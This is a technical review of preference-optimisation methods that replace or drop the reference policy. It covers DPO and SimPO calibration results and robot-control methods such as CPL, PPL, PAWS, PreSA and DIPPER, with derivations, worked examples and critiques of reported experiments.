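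The results on other abilities are mixed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a cleaned version of the MMLU knowledge test fell from 62.4% to 58.1% after DPO and 54.6% after SimPO. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 51.2% after DPO and 56.6% after SimPO. If the reference policy reliably preserved existing abilities, accuracy should have fallen less after DPO than after SimPO on both tests.

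### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined wrong factual answers that the model gives with near certainty (a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95). They trained copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same 3,000 preference pairs for one epoch, then asked each model 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

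| | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.378 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 |

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that the reference has a stabilising role, but the count of confident errors only weakly supports this. SimPO made 46 more confident errors than DPO, a difference of 0.2% of the questions. Changing β from 0.2 to 0.05 raised DPO's own count by more than that, from 1,595 to 1,701, and training DPO on a different preference dataset gave 1,718.

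SimPO also made more errors of every kind. Confident errors were 13.9% of all errors for each of the three models, so SimPO was wrong more often, but its errors were no more likely to be confident ones. Its distribution over the first token of an answer was less concentrated than DPO's (entropy 0.99 against 0.80), the opposite of what greater overconfidence would suggest.

The loss of accuracy is better evidence that the reference policy helps. SimPO scored 45.4%, below every DPO result in the β comparison (46.8% to 47.4%), and the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. However, the SimPO result comes from one run at one margin, and other settings might do better.

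DPO became overconfident as training continued, despite its reference policy. Over ten epochs, its confident errors peaked at 2,409 and its accuracy fell to 42.9%. Capping the reward margin, with a lower cap where the reference was uncertain, kept accuracy at 47.6% and reduced the errors to 1,480.

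## Contrastive Preference Learning on robot manipulation tasks

SimPO and ORPO leave out a reference policy that their users already have. In robot control, the only available policy may fail half of the time, and a penalty for deviating from it would preserve its failures. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) introduces CPL, which trains controllers from comparisons with no reference policy in the loss. CPL is similar in form to CPO, but it compares stretches of behaviour that span many states.

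### Regret instead of summed reward

A segment is a run of k states and actions. Two segments usually start from different states, unlike two responses to the same prompt.

Most earlier methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. This fails when the only reward comes at the end of a task. An arm that moves towards a cup and one that moves away from it both receive no reward, yet people would prefer the first. Hejna and colleagues therefore use a model from Knox and colleagues, in which people judge a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of optimal behaviour.

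Let V*(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) the same quantity if the first action is a. The advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) measures how much better or worse the action is than following the best policy. Regret is its negative. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(σ⁺ preferred to σ⁻) = σ( Σ γ^t A*(s_t⁺, a_t⁺) − Σ γ^t A*(s_t⁻, a_t⁻) )

where σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the two segments and the σ outside them is the logistic function. If actions have predictable effects, the sum for one segment simplifies to

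Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) = Σ γ^t r_t + γ^k V*(s_end) − V*(s_start)

The regret model thus takes the summed reward, adds the discounted value of the state where the segment ends and subtracts the value of the state where it began. Suppose reaching the cup is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, so a state n steps away is worth about 0.9^n. Two five-step segments start 10 steps away, but one ends 5 steps away and the other 15. Both have a summed reward of zero, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 0.23. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plotted both quantities for 5,000 samples from a task in which a robot picks an object out of a bin. The reward came mainly at completion, while the regret was spread over all the time steps.

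### Replacing the advantage with the policy

CPL assumes that the best policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. The solution has the familiar form π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Z(s), and in this setting α log Z(s) is exactly V*(s). Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

so the policy's log probabilities can stand in for the advantages in the preference model. The loss for a pair is

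L_CPL = −log σ( α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) )

Besides describing people's preferences better, the regret model keeps state values out of the formula. In DPO, Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Robot segments pass through different states, so with summed rewards the values at their ends would remain. Advantages already have V* subtracted, so nothing needs to cancel. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action, both segments start in the same state and the objective has a reference policy.

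Training with this loss requires no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always the optimal policy for some reward function. They also prove that, with unlimited comparisons from people whose preferences follow the regret model, it is the optimal policy for those people's reward function.

### The action that nobody compared

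With limited data, the loss can leave much of the policy undetermined. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which annotators compare only the first two and each wins equally often. The loss reaches its minimum of log 2 per comparison whenever the policy gives those two actions equal probability. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) are therefore optimal, even though the second puts 80% of its probability on an action that no annotator saw. On a real robot, possible state-action pairs vastly outnumber the comparisons, so such ties are widespread.

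If a reference policy had probabilities of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), a KL penalty on the policy's own behaviour, as in RLHF, would separate the two candidates, since their divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 1.36 nats. Using the same reference inside the loss, as DPO does, would leave them tied, as in the y₃ example in the first section.

Without an anchor, the loss can also push continuous commands past the values people prefer. On the robot-arm tasks, Hejna and colleagues use a normal distribution with fixed variance and compute the log probability of an action as minus its squared distance from the policy's average command, m. Suppose that in one state people prefer a command of 0.2 to a command of 0. The difference between the two log probabilities is −(m − 0.2)² + m² = 0.4m − 0.04, which increases with m indefinitely. The loss therefore pushes the average command past 0.2 towards the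 motor's limit, although the only evidence is that 0.2 is better than 0.

### Giving the rejected segment less weight

CPL's main substitute for a reference is a number λ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rejected segment's term:

L_CPL(λ) = −log σ( α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − λ α Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) )

If the log probabilities of both segments rise by the same amount, the original loss stays the same but this one falls. It therefore favours policies that give high probability to recorded actions. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss in the three-action example is 0.88 per comparison for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which breaks the tie in favour of the actions in the data. The change also slightly distorts the learned probabilities. If people chose the first action 80% of the time, the best fit would give it a probability of about 0.83 instead of 0.80.

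The factor λ comes from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They score a policy by how much closer its actions are to those in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one, using average distances rather than probabilities. Without λ, the score stays the same when both distances grow by the same amount, so a policy could drift away from even the preferred behaviour without penalty. Multiplying the distance to the rejected segment by λ penalises such drift.

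The same change gives the motor command a finite target. With λ = 0.5, the expression to maximise is −(m − 0.2)² + 0.5m², which peaks at m = 0.4. The policy still overshoots the preferred command of 0.2, by an amount equal to the gap between the preferred and rejected commands, but training no longer pushes it towards the motor's limit.

This protection does not cover states that occur only in rejected segments. In those states, lowering the probability of the recorded action still reduces the loss, and the loss does not determine which action should replace it. If every segment appears in only one comparison, half of them are only ever rejected. When annotators compare every segment with every other, nearly all segments are preferred at least once, which anchors the policy in many more states.

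### Pretraining and an explicit reference

The second substitute is behaviour cloning. Before using any preferences, Hejna and colleagues train the policy to imitate all the segments in the preference dataset, good and bad. On tasks where the policy observes positions directly, this takes 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The resulting policy is only a starting point, since no term in the later loss penalises moving away from it.

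Pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps where unfamiliar actions are particularly harmful, which makes it worthwhile to stay near the data. Unlike a good SFT language model, a controller cloned from mixed data starts with the behaviour of whatever policy collected that data.

The experiments also included two variants with a more explicit anchor. CPL (BC) adds an imitation term to the loss throughout training. The term comes from a constraint on KL(μ ‖ π), where μ is the policy behind the data, so it is the same kind of regulariser as the likelihood term in CPO. CPL (KL) first clones a reference policy μ from the data, then replaces each log π_θ(a|s) in the loss with log(π_θ(a|s)/μ(a|s)), which gives a multi-step version of DPO. As the three-action example suggested, this version still includes λ, set to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

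In the appendix's learning curves, the KL variant worked in many settings, but plain CPL with λ did well more consistently, and Hejna and colleagues chose it for their main results. A reference could still help in control, especially one built from expert demonstrations. The reference they tested imitated a policy that often failed, and the synthetic preferences came from an advantage function without a reference, which matched the assumptions of plain CPL.

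### Results with simulated labels

The main experiments use six tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors and drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 attempts with random noise added to its actions. The actual success rates ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer. They cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps.

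The researchers calculated each segment's regret from the value estimates of a separate controller, trained until it always succeeded, so no person labelled the segments. The "dense" dataset compares every pair of its 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons in all. The "sparse" dataset has 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons, one for every two segments.

The SFT baseline uses behaviour cloning, first on all the segments and then on only the preferred ones. The P-IQL baseline learns a reward from the comparisons and then maximises it with implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed datasets. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

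| Observations and data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Camera images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Camera images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL clearly beat P-IQL when the controller observed positions, but had little or no advantage when it worked from images. On images, CPL also trained faster and with a smaller model, taking 10.2 hours on one GPU with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL. With positions, cloning the best 5% of attempts, chosen by their true reward, gave an average success rate of only 48.6%, so CPL must have learned more from the comparisons than which attempts to copy.

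Two features of the experiments favour CPL. First, the labels follow the regret model that CPL's derivation assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that P-IQL should benefit too, because the reward it learns from these labels approximates the advantage and is therefore easy to maximise. Second, the reported scores are the peaks of the learning curves, after averaging over neighbouring checkpoints and repeated runs, which assumes that a developer can stop training before the policy overfits. Finding the peak took 25 trial episodes at each checkpoint, which a team with only recorded data could not run.

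Hejna and colleagues also trained a policy using PPO with a KL penalty, the standard method for language models. The policy collected 3.84 million additional state-action pairs, bringing its total to 25 times the data in the dense set, but it did not consistently beat CPL. It was very sensitive to the penalty's coefficient, which they set to 2 or 5. They attribute this sensitivity to the instability of the KL divergence with continuous actions and the noisy learning signal in long tasks.

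That instability can arise because the KL penalty grows as the policy's distribution narrows. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation w and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2w²). Shifting the average command by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats if w = 0.5 but 12.5 nats if w = 0.1, so the same coefficient penalises the same shift far more heavily as a controller becomes more precise. Hejna and colleagues found it crucial to stop w falling below 0.5, which fits this explanation. A KL penalty therefore needs more care on a robot than on text, even where a reference policy exists.

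### Results with human labels

The datasets of real preferences covered simulated walking and hopping robots, with either 100 or 500 comparisons each. That is too few to train CPL directly, so Hejna and colleagues used another part of An and colleagues' method. They trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. They did not pretrain with behaviour cloning. The Preference Transformer baseline learns its reward with a larger network and then, like P-IQL, applies implicit Q-learning.

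| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did well on three of the datasets and badly on Walker-Medium-Replay, where it scored 48.3 and P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause, because they learned that a single person had produced them by following rules planned in advance. Such labels may not resemble judgments of regret. If they are right, CPL's preference model may also fit other human labels poorly, since annotators often work from written rules.

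### Segments from several policies

Cho and colleagues suggest a different weakness, which might also matter for replay data, since a controller generates these at many stages of its training. CPL judges each action by Q*, the reward that would follow if the best policy took over afterwards, but the policy that produced the segment carried on, and it may have been a poor one. For example, an expert might get good results by approaching an object from the left, while a clumsier controller does better from the right. Annotators who see both will sometimes prefer left and sometimes right. An algorithm that assumes one expert produced all the segments will attribute this contradiction to randomness in the environment and learn the wrong behaviour.

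Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), records which policy produced each segment. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is that policy, and prove that

−regret = α ( log π*(a|s) − D(π ‖ π*; s, a) )

where D adds up the discounted KL divergences from π to the best policy over the states that π goes on to visit. The first term alone is CPL. The second draws the trained policy towards the controller that produced the preferred segment and pushes it away from the one that produced the rejected segment. Every comparison thus has two reference policies of its own, one of which repels. Neither has to be good overall, which suits a field without good references. Computing D exactly would require many new trials, so the method approximates it from the next L steps of the recorded segment. PPL kept λ = 0.5 in its offline experiments.

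Cho and colleagues made new datasets for the same six MetaWorld tasks. The "single" data come from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and the "mixed" data come from both these policies and others with a success rate of about 20%. The table again gives average success rates.

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Single, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
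| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL scored below SFT in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. SFT only imitates the preferred segments, so training on the comparisons made CPL worse than imitation. A reference policy serves partly to preserve existing competence, and CPL's substitutes for it, λ and pretraining, failed to do so here.

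CPL also trailed SFT on the single-policy data, so mixed policies can't be the whole explanation. On Hejna and colleagues' original datasets, CPL and PPL performed about equally, averaging 64.0 and 65.0 on the dense set in Cho and colleagues' runs. The new data also differ in other ways. Hejna and colleagues cut off each recording after the robot succeeded, so that successful steps would not dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues kept those steps, and they warn that their labels may be noisier. Their settings for the new runs also list no dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), although Hejna and colleagues found that it helped every method. CPL seems to depend heavily on how the data were prepared, but it's unclear which change made it perform worse.

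It is also uncertain how much of PPL's gain comes from knowing the policies. When the policy labels are missing, PPL can assume that each segment came from a controller that always takes the recorded actions. The loss then contains only the log probabilities in CPL, but every step after the first L steps has twice the weight. This is nearly CPL with α doubled. On single-policy data, this version did only slightly worse than full PPL, so a larger α might have given CPL much of PPL's gain. On mixed data it did substantially worse, which is better evidence that the labels matter.

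PPL also worked online, starting from random weights, with no behaviour cloning and no λ. Over five tasks it performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward model, with 8.8% of the parameters. Cho and colleagues explain that collecting new data reduces the problem of unfamiliar actions. If the policy drifts towards an action that nobody has compared, that action soon appears in a comparison. The Pythia summarisers overoptimised when trained online without a reference, but a frozen reward model scored their output. Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour can partly replace a reference policy, provided someone can supply them and the robot can try bad actions safely.

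*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies PPL's idea to language models. It replaces the entropy bonus with the usual KL penalty towards a reference and argues that regret is a suitable basis for feedback on the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Anchoring to the data

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, criticise direct methods such as CPL and PPL for struggling when preferences are scarce. They return to a KL constraint, but apply it to whole segments and use the recorded data as the reference. They first learn an advantage function A from the comparisons, then look for the distribution over segments with the highest average advantage within a fixed KL divergence of the data distribution p_D. The answer is

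p*(τ) ∝ p_D(τ) exp( A(τ)/λ )

where τ is a segment and λ is now a temperature, unrelated to CPL's factor. This is the formula for π* from the first section with the dataset in place of π_ref. The policy then imitates the recorded segments, each weighted by exp(A(τ)/λ). At λ = 1, a segment with an advantage 2 higher than another's counts 7.4 times as much.

A rejected segment gets a small weight, but the loss never penalises the policy for imitating it, so moving probability to unseen actions does not reduce the loss. In the three-action example, the two recorded actions get equal weights and imitation gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) without an extra regulariser. If λ is very large, all the weights are equal and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. If λ is very small, the policy copies only a few segments. Taranovic and colleagues therefore set λ by choosing how many segments should effectively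 contribute.

PAWS weights whole segments because comparisons provide little information about single steps. For example, the labels can't show whether a total advantage of −2 comes from one serious mistake or several small ones. A drawback is that the policy imitates a good segment's mistakes as strongly as its successes. In the paper's experiments on simulated manipulation and locomotion, PAWS consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods.

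Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, restore an explicit reference policy, which serves as a baseline as it does in DPO. Their method, PreSA, uses the KL version of CPL with a reference cloned from the data, and adds a label marking each segment as safe or unsafe. A segment's safety score is the discounted sum of β log(π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over its steps, minus the average of that sum across all segments. Training minimises the preference loss subject to the constraint that these scores match the safety labels well enough.

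Across ten representative tasks from SafetyGym, a set of simulated navigation and movement tasks, PreSA's average cost was 0.78, where anything below 1 counts as safe. A method that learns separate reward and cost models had a similar reward but an average cost of 1.50. Changing the anchor's strength, α, had an erratic effect. On the BallRun task, the cost was about 0.1 with α at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, but 2.8 at 0.6. Gong and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of α, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

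They also collected human feedback on simulated driving and compared PreSA with CPL trained on overall preferences, for which annotators weighed progress and safety together. Evaluators judged 85% of PreSA's drives safe and 77% of CPL's. With 60 drives per method, the difference is five drives, which could easily be due to chance.

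## DIPPER: a feasibility value in place of a reference policy

PAWS and PreSA keep a policy near recorded behaviour, so they need recordings of good behaviour. A robot that learns by trial and error starts with no such recordings. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) state that good pre-trained reference policies are typically unavailable in robotics, and they build a substitute from the robot's own abilities. Their method, DIPPER, splits the controller into a higher policy that sets subgoals and a lower policy that pursues them. Training favours subgoals that the lower policy already pursues about as well as any policy could.

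### A controller with two levels

The higher policy observes the state s and the final goal g*, and chooses a subgoal g, such as a position for the gripper. The lower policy then issues motor commands for K time steps to try to reach it, and the higher policy chooses again. In the simulated kitchen that Singh and colleagues use, an episode lasts 225 steps and K is 15, so the higher policy makes 15 decisions instead of 225. This helps when the only task reward comes at the end, because there are fewer decisions to credit for a success. The lower policy has its own reward, 1 for each step the robot is within a small distance of the subgoal and 0 otherwise, so it can learn even from attempts that fail the task.

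Training both levels at once causes two problems. The first, called non-stationarity, is that the rewards and results of a given subgoal change as the lower policy changes. For example, early in training the higher policy might send the gripper to a point above a block, and the lower policy might knock the block away. The stored experience still records that subgoal as a failure after the lower policy has learned to carry it out. The second problem is that the higher policy may choose subgoals that the lower policy cannot reach, so the attempt fails even if the subgoal was a sensible step towards the goal.

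To deal with the shifting rewards, DIPPER trains the higher policy on comparisons between whole sequences of subgoals, using a form of DPO. The lower policy learns with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues argue that the comparisons are stationary, because each label depends on the states the robot reached and stays the same when the lower policy changes. This solves only part of the problem, because the old lower policy helped determine which states the robot reached. A label can therefore stay the same while what it implies about the subgoals goes out of date. DIPPER keeps adding new attempts to the dataset, which should lessen the effect of outdated labels.

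### From a constraint to a penalty

DIPPER's treatment of unreachable subgoals comes from bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The higher policy must perform as well as possible on the task, subject to the constraint that the lower policy is the best one for the subgoals it receives.

Let V(s, g) be the total reward that the lower policy can expect from state s while pursuing subgoal g, and V*(s, g) the same quantity for the best possible lower policy. Their difference is the shortfall:

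d(s, g) = V(s, g) − V*(s, g)

No policy can beat the best one, so the shortfall is zero or negative, and the condition on the lower policy amounts to d(s, g) ≥ 0. Enforcing this for every state and subgoal would be intractable. Singh and colleagues apply it only to the pairs that the higher policy visits, and they turn it into a penalty of strength λ (unrelated to the λ in CPL). The higher policy then maximises the expected value of

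Σ_t [ r(s_t, g_t, g*) + λ d(s_t, g_t) + β H(π_H(·|s_t, g*)) ]

where r is the task reward, π_H is the higher policy and the last term is an entropy bonus.

The constraint requires the lower policy to improve until it handles every subgoal it receives. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means the higher policy can also reduce the shortfall, by choosing easier subgoals. Once the lower policy is optimal, d is zero everywhere, so the penalty guides training without changing the ideal solution.

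Subtracting V* keeps the penalty from favouring subgoals merely because they are close. With K = 15, the lower policy can earn a reward of 15 for a subgoal at the gripper's current position, but only 5 for one that takes ten steps to reach. Even if the lower policy moved perfectly, a penalty based on V alone would favour the nearby subgoal by 10λ, whereas the shortfall from V* would be zero for both.

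The subtraction also means that an unreachable subgoal incurs no penalty, a problem Singh and colleagues do not discuss. If a subgoal lies inside a solid wall, no lower policy can reach it, so V and V* are both zero and so is the shortfall. The penalty therefore measures how much the lower policy still has to learn about a subgoal, not whether the robot can reach it.

### The loss and the reference inside it

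To get a loss, Singh and colleagues combine the task reward and the penalty into R_t = r_t + λd_t. As in CPL, β log π* is the advantage of an action under the best entropy-regularised policy, where the actions are now subgoals. Let W*(s) be the expected future total from state s under the best higher policy, including the entropy bonus. If subgoals have predictable effects, then

R_t = W*(s_t) − W*(s_{t+1}) + β log π*(g_t|s_t)

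with g* left out for brevity. Adding this up over an episode cancels every W* except the one for the starting state, s₀, since the value after the end is zero. Moving the penalty to the other side leaves the total task reward:

Σ r_t = W*(s₀) + Σ [ β log π*(g_t|s_t) − λ d(s_t, g_t) ]

The Bradley-Terry model compares the total task rewards of two episodes. If they have the same start and the same final goal, W*(s₀) cancels and the loss is

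L = −log σ( Σ [ β log π_θ(g_t⁺|s_t⁺) − λ d_t⁺ ] − Σ [ β log π_θ(g_t⁻|s_t⁻) − λ d_t⁻ ] )

where plus marks the preferred episode and minus the rejected one.

Each bracket equals β log( π_θ / exp(λd/β) ), so exp(λd/β) stands where DPO has the reference policy. The published paper does not write this reference down, but the first version of the work did. In it, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *DIPPER*, proposed replacing the missing reference with

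π_ref(g|s) = exp( λ d(s, g)/β ) / Z(s)

where their symbol for β was α. It gives the highest probability to subgoals with no shortfall, and the probability falls exponentially as the shortfall grows.

Suppose the higher policy can choose from three subgoals in some state, with λ = β = 1. The lower policy handles the easy subgoal perfectly and the hard one badly, but the hard one earns the most task reward.

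| Subgoal | Shortfall | Implied reference | Task reward | Best policy, implied reference | Best policy, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Medium | −1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Hard | −3 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

With a uniform reference, the higher policy would choose the hard subgoal 79% of the time, and the lower policy would usually fail to reach it. The implied reference lowers the probability of choosing that subgoal to 21%. If practice reduces the subgoal's shortfall to −1, the probability rises to 67%. Once all the shortfalls are zero, the implied reference is uniform and the probability is 79%. DIPPER therefore acts like a curriculum, making hard subgoals more likely as the lower policy learns to reach them.

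An SFT reference stays fixed, so developers can measure how far a language model has moved from it. DIPPER's reference changes with every update to the lower policy, so a small divergence from it doesn't show how far the robot's behaviour has changed since the start of training. The changing reference also brings back some of the non-stationarity that the fixed labels were meant to remove. Singh and colleagues reply that the regularisation uses the current value estimate and so causes no non-stationarity. Using the current estimate avoids stale values, but the higher policy's target still changes during training.

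In ordinary DPO, raising β keeps the policy closer to a fixed reference. In DIPPER, β also appears inside the reference, so raising it alone flattens the reference. At β = 10 with λ still 1, the best policy in the example chooses the three subgoals 36%, 32% and 32% of the time. To keep the policy closer to the same reference, a developer would have to raise λ and β together.

### Which state terms cancel

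Two episodes pass through different states, like the segments in CPL, so DPO's normalisers do not cancel between them. The first version of DIPPER applied the one-step DPO formula at each state, which gives a term α log Z(s_t) for every step, but then left these terms out of the final loss as if they cancelled.

The published appendix repairs the derivation by working with values, so that only W*(s₀) has to cancel. It cancels only if both episodes have the same start and final goal, a condition the experiments may not meet. The maze walls, block positions and goals are random in these tasks, and Singh and colleagues do not explain how they match pairs. If they compared an episode that began beside its goal with one that began two rooms away, the first would usually be preferred. The loss would then credit its subgoals for an advantage that came from the starting position. CPL avoids this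 problem when the labels reflect regret, because regret already accounts for the starting state.

The derivation also assumes that a subgoal always leads to the same next state. But the lower policy samples its actions and keeps changing, so the same subgoal can lead to different states. The total reward then includes a term for luck, and the loss credits the subgoals for lucky outcomes. Singh and colleagues themselves list stochastic transitions among the reasons DPO is difficult to apply to robots.

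The match with a reference policy is also exact only for a single decision. Over several steps, a KL penalty towards the normalised reference would subtract an extra β log Z(s) at each state, where Z(s) is the sum of exp(λd/β) over the available subgoals, but DIPPER's objective has no such term. In the example, Z is 1.42, so β log Z is 0.35. In a state where the lower policy has mastered all three subgoals, β log Z is log 3, or 1.10. Compared with the KL-regularised objective, DIPPER therefore favours visiting this second state, where the robot has more options, by an extra 0.75. This bias could be useful, but a reference policy would not add it.

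### Estimating the best possible value

Computing V* would require the best possible lower policy, which training is meant to find. Singh and colleagues replace it with V_m, the value function after m gradient updates. The published algorithm obtains V_m by updating V itself. Taken literally, this makes V − V_m the recent change in the estimate. If the lower policy never reaches a subgoal, both values stay near zero and the penalty disappears. If it is just learning to reach the subgoal, V_m rises above V and the penalty grows. The approximation measures the shortfall only if m updates bring the estimate close to V*, and the paper does not test whether they do.

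Earlier versions handled the value differently. The first kept an estimate of V* and dropped V. *Hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead required V to exceed a small positive threshold, δ. With sparse rewards, a lower policy that never reaches its subgoal has a value of zero, so the subgoal inside the wall would fail this condition. The condition would also bring back the preference for subgoals close to the robot.

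A more basic problem with both versions is that their final losses add λ times the value to β log π_θ, whereas the published loss subtracts λd. When the labels depend only on the task reward, the best fit to the older losses is proportional to exp((r − λV)/β), which favours subgoals that the lower policy handles badly. If V* is 3 for all three subgoals in the example, V is 3, 2 and 0, and the hard subgoal gets 98% of the probability, more than under a uniform reference. Both papers nevertheless report that the value term improved success rates, which is hard to reconcile with the losses as printed unless the code used the opposite sign.

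### Results on four tasks

Singh and colleagues tested DIPPER on four simulated tasks with five random seeds each. In the maze task, a robot arm moves its closed gripper through four rooms with randomly placed walls. In the second task, the arm picks up a block and carries it to a target, and in the third it pushes a block there. In the kitchen task, it has to complete a sequence such as opening a microwave and then turning a gas knob. The robot receives a task reward only when it comes close to the final goal.

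| Task | Steps per episode | Steps per subgoal | Human demonstrations | Methods that beat DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 225 | 15 | 0 | HAC, SAGA, RAPS |
| Pick and place | 50 | 7 | 1 | None |
| Push | 50 | 7 | 1 | None |
| Kitchen | 225 | 15 | 1 | None |

The three methods that won in the maze also use subgoals or ready-made skills. HAC trains the higher policy as though the lower one were already optimal, and SAGA trains a second network to keep subgoals in line with the lower policy's current state. RAPS uses hand-designed skills. Its only skill for the maze moves the gripper straight towards a subgoal. In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues described this skill as nearly perfect for the task. None of the three methods did well on the harder tasks.

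For those harder tasks, the lower policy also imitated one human demonstration. The baselines had the same help, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But DIPPER beat every alternative only on tasks with a demonstration, and the experiments don't show how much its success depended on the demonstration. A demonstration provides a little of the approved behaviour that a reference policy would normally supply.

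In the abstract, Singh and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over the best existing methods. They present success rates only as curves and do not specify whether the 40% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The labels on the success axes stop at 40% for pick and place, 30% for push and 80% for the kitchen. Even the best controller therefore failed to move a block more than half the time, and a gain of 40 percentage points on the pushing task would be impossible.

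Two of the baselines use a uniform reference. DPO-FLAT applies DPO to a single policy that controls the arm directly, and DIPPER clearly beat it on every task. This comparison changes both the reference and the structure of the controller, so it mostly shows the value of subgoals. DIPPER-No-V is more informative because it keeps both levels and removes only the value term.

DIPPER also beat this variant, though only narrowly on some tasks. In the first version of the paper, the value term made a large difference for pick and place and for pushing, but only a slight one in the maze and the kitchen. The published paper gives no figures for the gap. On this evidence, on some tasks it is better to know what the lower policy can do than to have no reference, and much of DIPPER's lead over other methods comes from its two levels and its use of comparisons.

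Comparing DIPPER with *PIPER* (2024), an earlier method from the same group, tests DPO against reinforcement learning. PIPER learns a reward model from comparisons and uses it to replace the rewards in the higher policy's stored experience, so that those rewards no longer depend on an outdated lower policy. It also has a term that favours feasible subgoals. DIPPER did better on all four tasks, but Singh and colleagues ran PIPER without hindsight relabelling, a technique named in its full title that treats a state the robot happened to reach as if it had been the goal. They left it out to make the comparison fair, since DIPPER doesn't use it. The result therefore doesn't show whether DIPPER would beat the complete method, for which *PIPER* reports success rates above 50% in difficult environments with sparse rewards.

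### Whether the subgoals became reachable

Singh and colleagues introduce two measures to check that DIPPER fixes the problems it was designed for. One is the average distance between the subgoal and the state the robot reached. The other is the lower policy's estimate of the reward it will get for the subgoals it receives. DIPPER consistently had shorter distances and higher estimates than DIPPER-No-V, HAC, RAPS and an ordinary two-level controller.

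This is reasonable evidence that the robot could reach its subgoals. It is weaker evidence that the subgoals were useful, since a higher policy that always chose the gripper's current position would score perfectly on both measures. The estimates also come from a different learned network for each method, and such networks can be overconfident. Neither measure directly tests non-stationarity. That would require tracking how the result of the same subgoal changes during training.

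When Singh and colleagues varied λ, small values led to unreachable subgoals, while large ones made the higher policy repeat easy subgoals without reaching the final goal. A large β caused too much exploration and a small one too little. They describe the method as not extremely sensitive to these settings, but also call choosing suitable values essential. They chose theirs by grid search, but their list of settings omits them, so the ratio λ/β, which determines how strongly the implied reference favours easy subgoals, is unknown.

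### Preferences without people

A program, not a person, compared the episodes in these experiments. It counted how many subgoal periods in each episode ended with the robot close to the final goal, and preferred the episode with the higher count. In a task with 15 periods, a robot that arrives at the end of the sixth and stays there scores 10, and one that arrives at the end of the tenth scores 6. This labelling method comes from PIPER, whose abstract justifies it by saying that human feedback is usually impractical to obtain.

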